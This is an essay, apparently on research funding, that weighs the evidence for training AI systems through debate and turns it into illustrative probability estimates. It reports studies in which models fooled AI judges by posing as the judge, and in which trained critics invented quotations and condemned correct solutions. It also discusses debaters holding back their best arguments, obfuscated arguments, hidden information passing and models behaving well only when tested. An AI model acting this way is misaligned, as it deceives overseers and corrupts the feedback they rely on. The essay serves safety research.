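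Liam Brunt, Josh Lerner and Tom Nicholas studied a century of prizes for farm machinery and other inventions in England. They found that the prizes attracted many competitors and seemed to improve the quality of patents. This is evidence that rewards encourage useful inventions when judges can see whether a machine works. The study doesn't show that paying for inventions after they are made selects better projects than reading proposals does.

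AI safety lacks such a clear test. A funder could reward a method that makes debate judges more accurate, or one that three AI companies adopt. It can't easily reward a fall in the risk of catastrophe, because nobody can observe that risk. Researchers would therefore aim for whatever the funder could measure, and the claim that this result lowers the risk would still depend on a path-to-impact story.

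Paying for success can also encourage dangerous projects. Suppose a project is equally likely to do $1 million worth of good or $3 million worth of harm, an average of $1 million of harm. If the funder pays the full value of any benefit but charges nothing for harm, investors can expect to receive $500,000, so they may back the project if it costs them less than that. To prevent this, the funder could refuse to reward work that was reckless when it began, even if it turned out well. But someone would then have to judge from the original plan what the team should have expected.

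## One story assessed link by link: training AI systems through debate

Researchers have been testing parts of the debate story since 2018, and its supporters have published the assumptions it still needs. There is fairly good evidence for link 1 and almost none for link 4. The probabilities given for each link below are illustrative, and someone who read the same studies could reasonably choose others.

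### What its supporters assume

Buhl and colleagues openly state the assumptions their safety case depends on. Developers need evidence that the debaters aren't holding back their best arguments, and nobody yet knows how to get it reliably. Human judgments must also be free of large systematic errors. Random mistakes should cancel out during training, but a debater can learn to exploit a mistake that judges make consistently.

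A dishonest debater can also make an argument that nobody can refute, by splitting a false claim into many smaller ones. Only one of these is wrong, and neither side could find it in any realistic amount of time. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes rules to prevent it. The opponent gives each smaller claim a probability and doesn't have to point to the flaw. These rules give useful answers only if small errors in the probabilities don't change the conclusion.

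Finally, mistakes must do little harm. In Buhl and colleagues' example, the AI research assistant works in a sealed data centre that developers reset after each task, so it would need many bad actions to sabotage anything important. They conclude that their argument "is not strong with current techniques". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) makes the broader criticism that alignment researchers mostly use safety cases to justify a system after development, whereas safety-critical industries use them throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards.

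### Do debates help judges find the truth?

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) reported encouraging early experiments in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. AI models debated questions about a science-fiction story that only the debaters could read. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they saw only the question and the possible answers, and AI judges were right 76% of the time, compared with 48%. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate. But much of the benefit may have come from debaters quoting the hidden story. Later in 2024, Zachary Kenton and others at Google DeepMind tested debate on tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, and it no longer consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

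In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) also hid nothing from the judges. People chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known technology, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one side, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. But the debate group had only about 90 people and started below 50%, and its final score isn't clearly better than guessing. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy from 46% to 65%. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

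Debate may help only when the critic is better than the judge at evaluating solutions. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, asked AI judges whether solutions to programming and logic problems were correct. Adding a critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of debater and judge, on a scale that gives right and wrong solutions equal weight. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising correct solutions, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without checking them. Where debate helped, a single round of criticism gave nearly all the benefit.

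Rhetoric can also sway the verdict. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used manipulative rhetoric, such as needless jargon or logical fallacies. Verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards the manipulative side, which was wrong in half of these debates. Liu and colleagues tested only manipulations that had swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may matter less.

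### When the debaters are much stronger

Most experiments have used modest gaps in ability, such as Claude Opus 4.6 debating with Opus 4.5 as the judge. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to predict what happens with larger gaps. They gave models chess-style ratings as debaters and as judges. On one set of questions, more capable models were better judges but hardly better at misleading a judge, which is a good sign for link 2.

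They then modelled a chain of oversight, in which a trusted system judges a slightly stronger one, which then judges the next. Across a gap of 400 rating points, where people would prefer the stronger system's answers about ten times out of eleven, debate succeeded 51.7% of the time. The three other oversight games they tested each succeeded at most 14% of the time. The success rate fell for stronger systems. The model also assumes that the debaters really oppose each other.

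*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) gives a reason to worry about this link. In conversations with people, AI models gained less of an advantage from arguing for the truth than human persuaders did. The researchers suggest that the advantage may shrink further as AI systems become more persuasive. Khan and colleagues found the opposite trend, but their debaters could support true answers with verified quotations.

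### What models learn by winning debates

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported an early attempt to train debaters, but again the judge couldn't read the story under discussion. The best test of link 3 so far is Kenton, Janzer and colleagues' *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). RLAIF means training a model on an AI judge's verdicts. The researchers trained a Gemini model on competition-style maths problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. The judge assessed each solution on its own in one version, and after a critic had attacked it in the debate version. The same model played solver and critic, and training rewarded it in each role for convincing the judge.

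Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained comments in which it posed as the judge or the critic. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, up from 72.6% without one, and stayed near its peak for much longer. Training that used the correct answers peaked at 77.3%. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, letting the solver reply to the critic recovered most of the lost accuracy.

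By the end of training, the critic rarely conceded that a solution was correct, even when it was instructed to confirm correct solutions. It routinely invented quotations when arguing before the weakened judge. Kenton and colleagues had to limit its criticism to 150 words or fewer, because it otherwise won almost every debate by writing at length. Training therefore made the model a more accurate solver, which is part of what link 3 requires, but also made it a less honest critic.

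*Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy*, by Wells and colleagues, reports the same split in a smaller experiment. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to condemn correct solutions in emotive language, sometimes after first agreeing with them, and the weak judge increasingly believed the critic. These results come from one training run per version.

The judge's quality seems to matter a great deal. In the mathematical model of *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), slightly unreliable feedback can disproportionately harm what debaters learn. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on AI judges' verdicts without debate. Late in training, the best judge accepted about half of the wrong answers, while the others accepted 76% to 99%. But Wang mostly tested judges at least as large as the model being trained,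 so the study provides little evidence about much weaker judges.

### Honesty on tasks that nobody checks

None of these studies measured whether debate training makes models more honest outside the training tasks. Kenton and colleagues left tests of deception for future work, and Wells and colleagues measured accuracy because honesty is harder to define. The closest evidence is an experiment in which Kenton and colleagues told the model to give wrong answers. Training overcame that instruction, but only on maths problems, where a correct solution was probably the easiest way to win. Anthropic's experiments with Claude are a reason for caution because training on cases like those in a test did not improve behaviour on separate audits.

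Buhl and colleagues partly avoid relying on link 4. Under their plan, developers keep running debates on the system's answers and actions while it is in use, and retrain it on the results. This leaves few tasks unchecked, but it works only where a few mistakes can't cause a disaster.

A debater can also do harm without lying. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) prove that in one form of debate, a debater can slant its claims slightly without losing, and so pass on information unrelated to the question. The amount may be tiny in each round, but it can add up over many.

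### Adoption and timing

AI companies have some reason to adopt debate. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, made AI-assisted oversight part of Google DeepMind's first line of defence against misaligned AI. They prefer methods that fit easily into current training. Debate fits, but it takes more training steps and complicates the software. Still, a company that trains models on questions without known answers can't see when accuracy starts to drop, so a method that prevents the drop has commercial value. RLHF spread for a similar reason, because it made products better.

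Time to develop debate may be short. Shah and colleagues thought it plausible in 2025 that developers would build very powerful AI by 2030. Kenton and colleagues' results, which cover only maths, came eight years after the first proposal for debate. Wells and colleagues mainly want to use debate to train AI systems that do alignment research, and they expect such systems soon.

### From six links to one estimate

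| Link | Illustrative chance | Range | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The truthful side wins more often | 80% | 65–90% | Debate helps people and some AI judges |
| 2. It still wins when debaters far exceed the judge | 50% | 25–70% | Most tests used small gaps |
| 3. Training makes models more truthful | 60% | 40–80% | Solvers improved, but critics became less honest |
| 4. Truthfulness carries over to unchecked tasks | 30% | 10–50% | No direct test |
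| 5. Developers adopt the method | 60% | 40–80% | It fits current training but costs more |
| 6. The method is ready in time | 50% | 25–70% | Progress has been slow |

Each figure should assume that the earlier links hold. Multiplying them gives a 2.2% chance that the whole story holds. The lowest figures give 0.07% and the highest 14%, though an evaluator is unlikely to be too optimistic or too pessimistic about every link at once.

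People usually adjust too little for earlier successes, so suppose the figures for links 2, 3 and 4 describe each link alone. All three links depend on whether judges can stay reliable while training rewards models for fooling them. Suppose there is a 50% chance that they can, and that the three links then have chances of 70%, 80% and 45%, but only 30%, 40% and 15% if they can't. The averages still match the table, but the chance that all three links hold rises from 9% to 13.5%, and the chance of the whole story rises to 3.2%.

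Debate could also help if only part of the story came true. Under Buhl and colleagues' plan, the debaters are only somewhat stronger than people, and debate continues while the system is in use. Link 2 might then have a 70% chance of holding, and link 4 could be replaced by the condition that mistakes stay rare and harmless enough, which might have a 60% chance. With a similar allowance for the shared cause, the chance of at least this limited success is about 7%, including the 3% chance that the whole story comes true.

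A company could skip debate training and use a critic to check the answers of finished models. If there is a 60% chance that critics help on the tasks that matter, a 70% chance that companies use them, and an 80% chance that the method is ready in time, the chance of a benefit this way is about 34%. Including the training routes brings the chance of some benefit to between 34% and 38%, depending on how much the routes overlap. These figures don't subtract what companies would have done anyway, and many might have used AI critics even if nobody had researched debate.

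The estimate for the whole story depends heavily on link 4, the weakest. If link 4 has a 10% chance, the story's chance falls from 3.2% to 1.1%, and at 60% it rises to 6.5%. The more limited plan stays at 7% either way because it doesn't rely on unchecked tasks.

### A test of link 4

Link 4 is also where an inexpensive test could change the estimate most. Becoming certain that link 4 holds would more than triple the whole story's 3.2% chance, whereas certainty about link 1 would raise it only to 4%.

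The test needs models trained through debate. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization* describes a substitute for training, in which researchers generate many solutions and criticisms and favour those that do best with the judge. On some tasks, adding a critic stopped the chosen solutions from fooling the judge, but favouring the most effective criticisms brought no measurable further gain. Because the model never changes, this method can't show whether honesty spreads to other tasks. Google DeepMind has already trained suitable models, and outsiders could train smaller open ones, as Wells and colleagues did.

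Researchers could compare a model before training with copies trained on a judge's verdicts alone and copies trained through debate, using three separate runs of each kind of training. Each model would face 1,000 situations unrelated to maths. The researchers would first ask a neutral question to find out what the model believes, then give it a reason to say something else. For example, it might have to report to a manager on a programming task it had failed to finish. They would count how often it contradicted its earlier answer.

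The funder should set the stopping rule beforehand. It could stop paying for debate as a way to make models honest on unchecked tasks if the debate-trained copies misled people at least as often as the original model. It could also stop if their rate of misleading people was less than 5 percentage points below that of the copies trained on the judge alone. Work on critics for finished models could continue.

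Suppose debate would pass this test 80% of the time if link 4 were true and 25% of the time if it were false. A pass would raise the probability of link 4 from 30% to 58%, and that of the whole story to about 6%. A failure would lower them to 10% and 1%. Even a pass would leave some doubt, because a more capable model might recognise the test and behave well only during it.

### If an evaluator had read only the story

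Buhl and colleagues also summarise their argument in two sentences, listing most of the assumptions above without saying how doubtful they are. The parts fit together, and someone who read only this summary would have little reason to object.

That reader might start from a base rate of 5%, give the story the same weight as in the earlier example of 2,000 imaginary agendas, and arrive at 7.7%. The link-by-link estimate for the more limited plan is close to that, at about 7%, but the similarity means little because both numbers are based on invented figures. Someone who gave each of the six links a 70% chance would get 12% for the whole story, nearly four times the estimate of 3.2%.

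The reader would also not know that critics had learned to invent quotations, or that nobody had tested link 4, so they might fund a large training run straight away. An evaluator who had checked the links could fund the honesty test first and support critics for finished models while waiting for the result.
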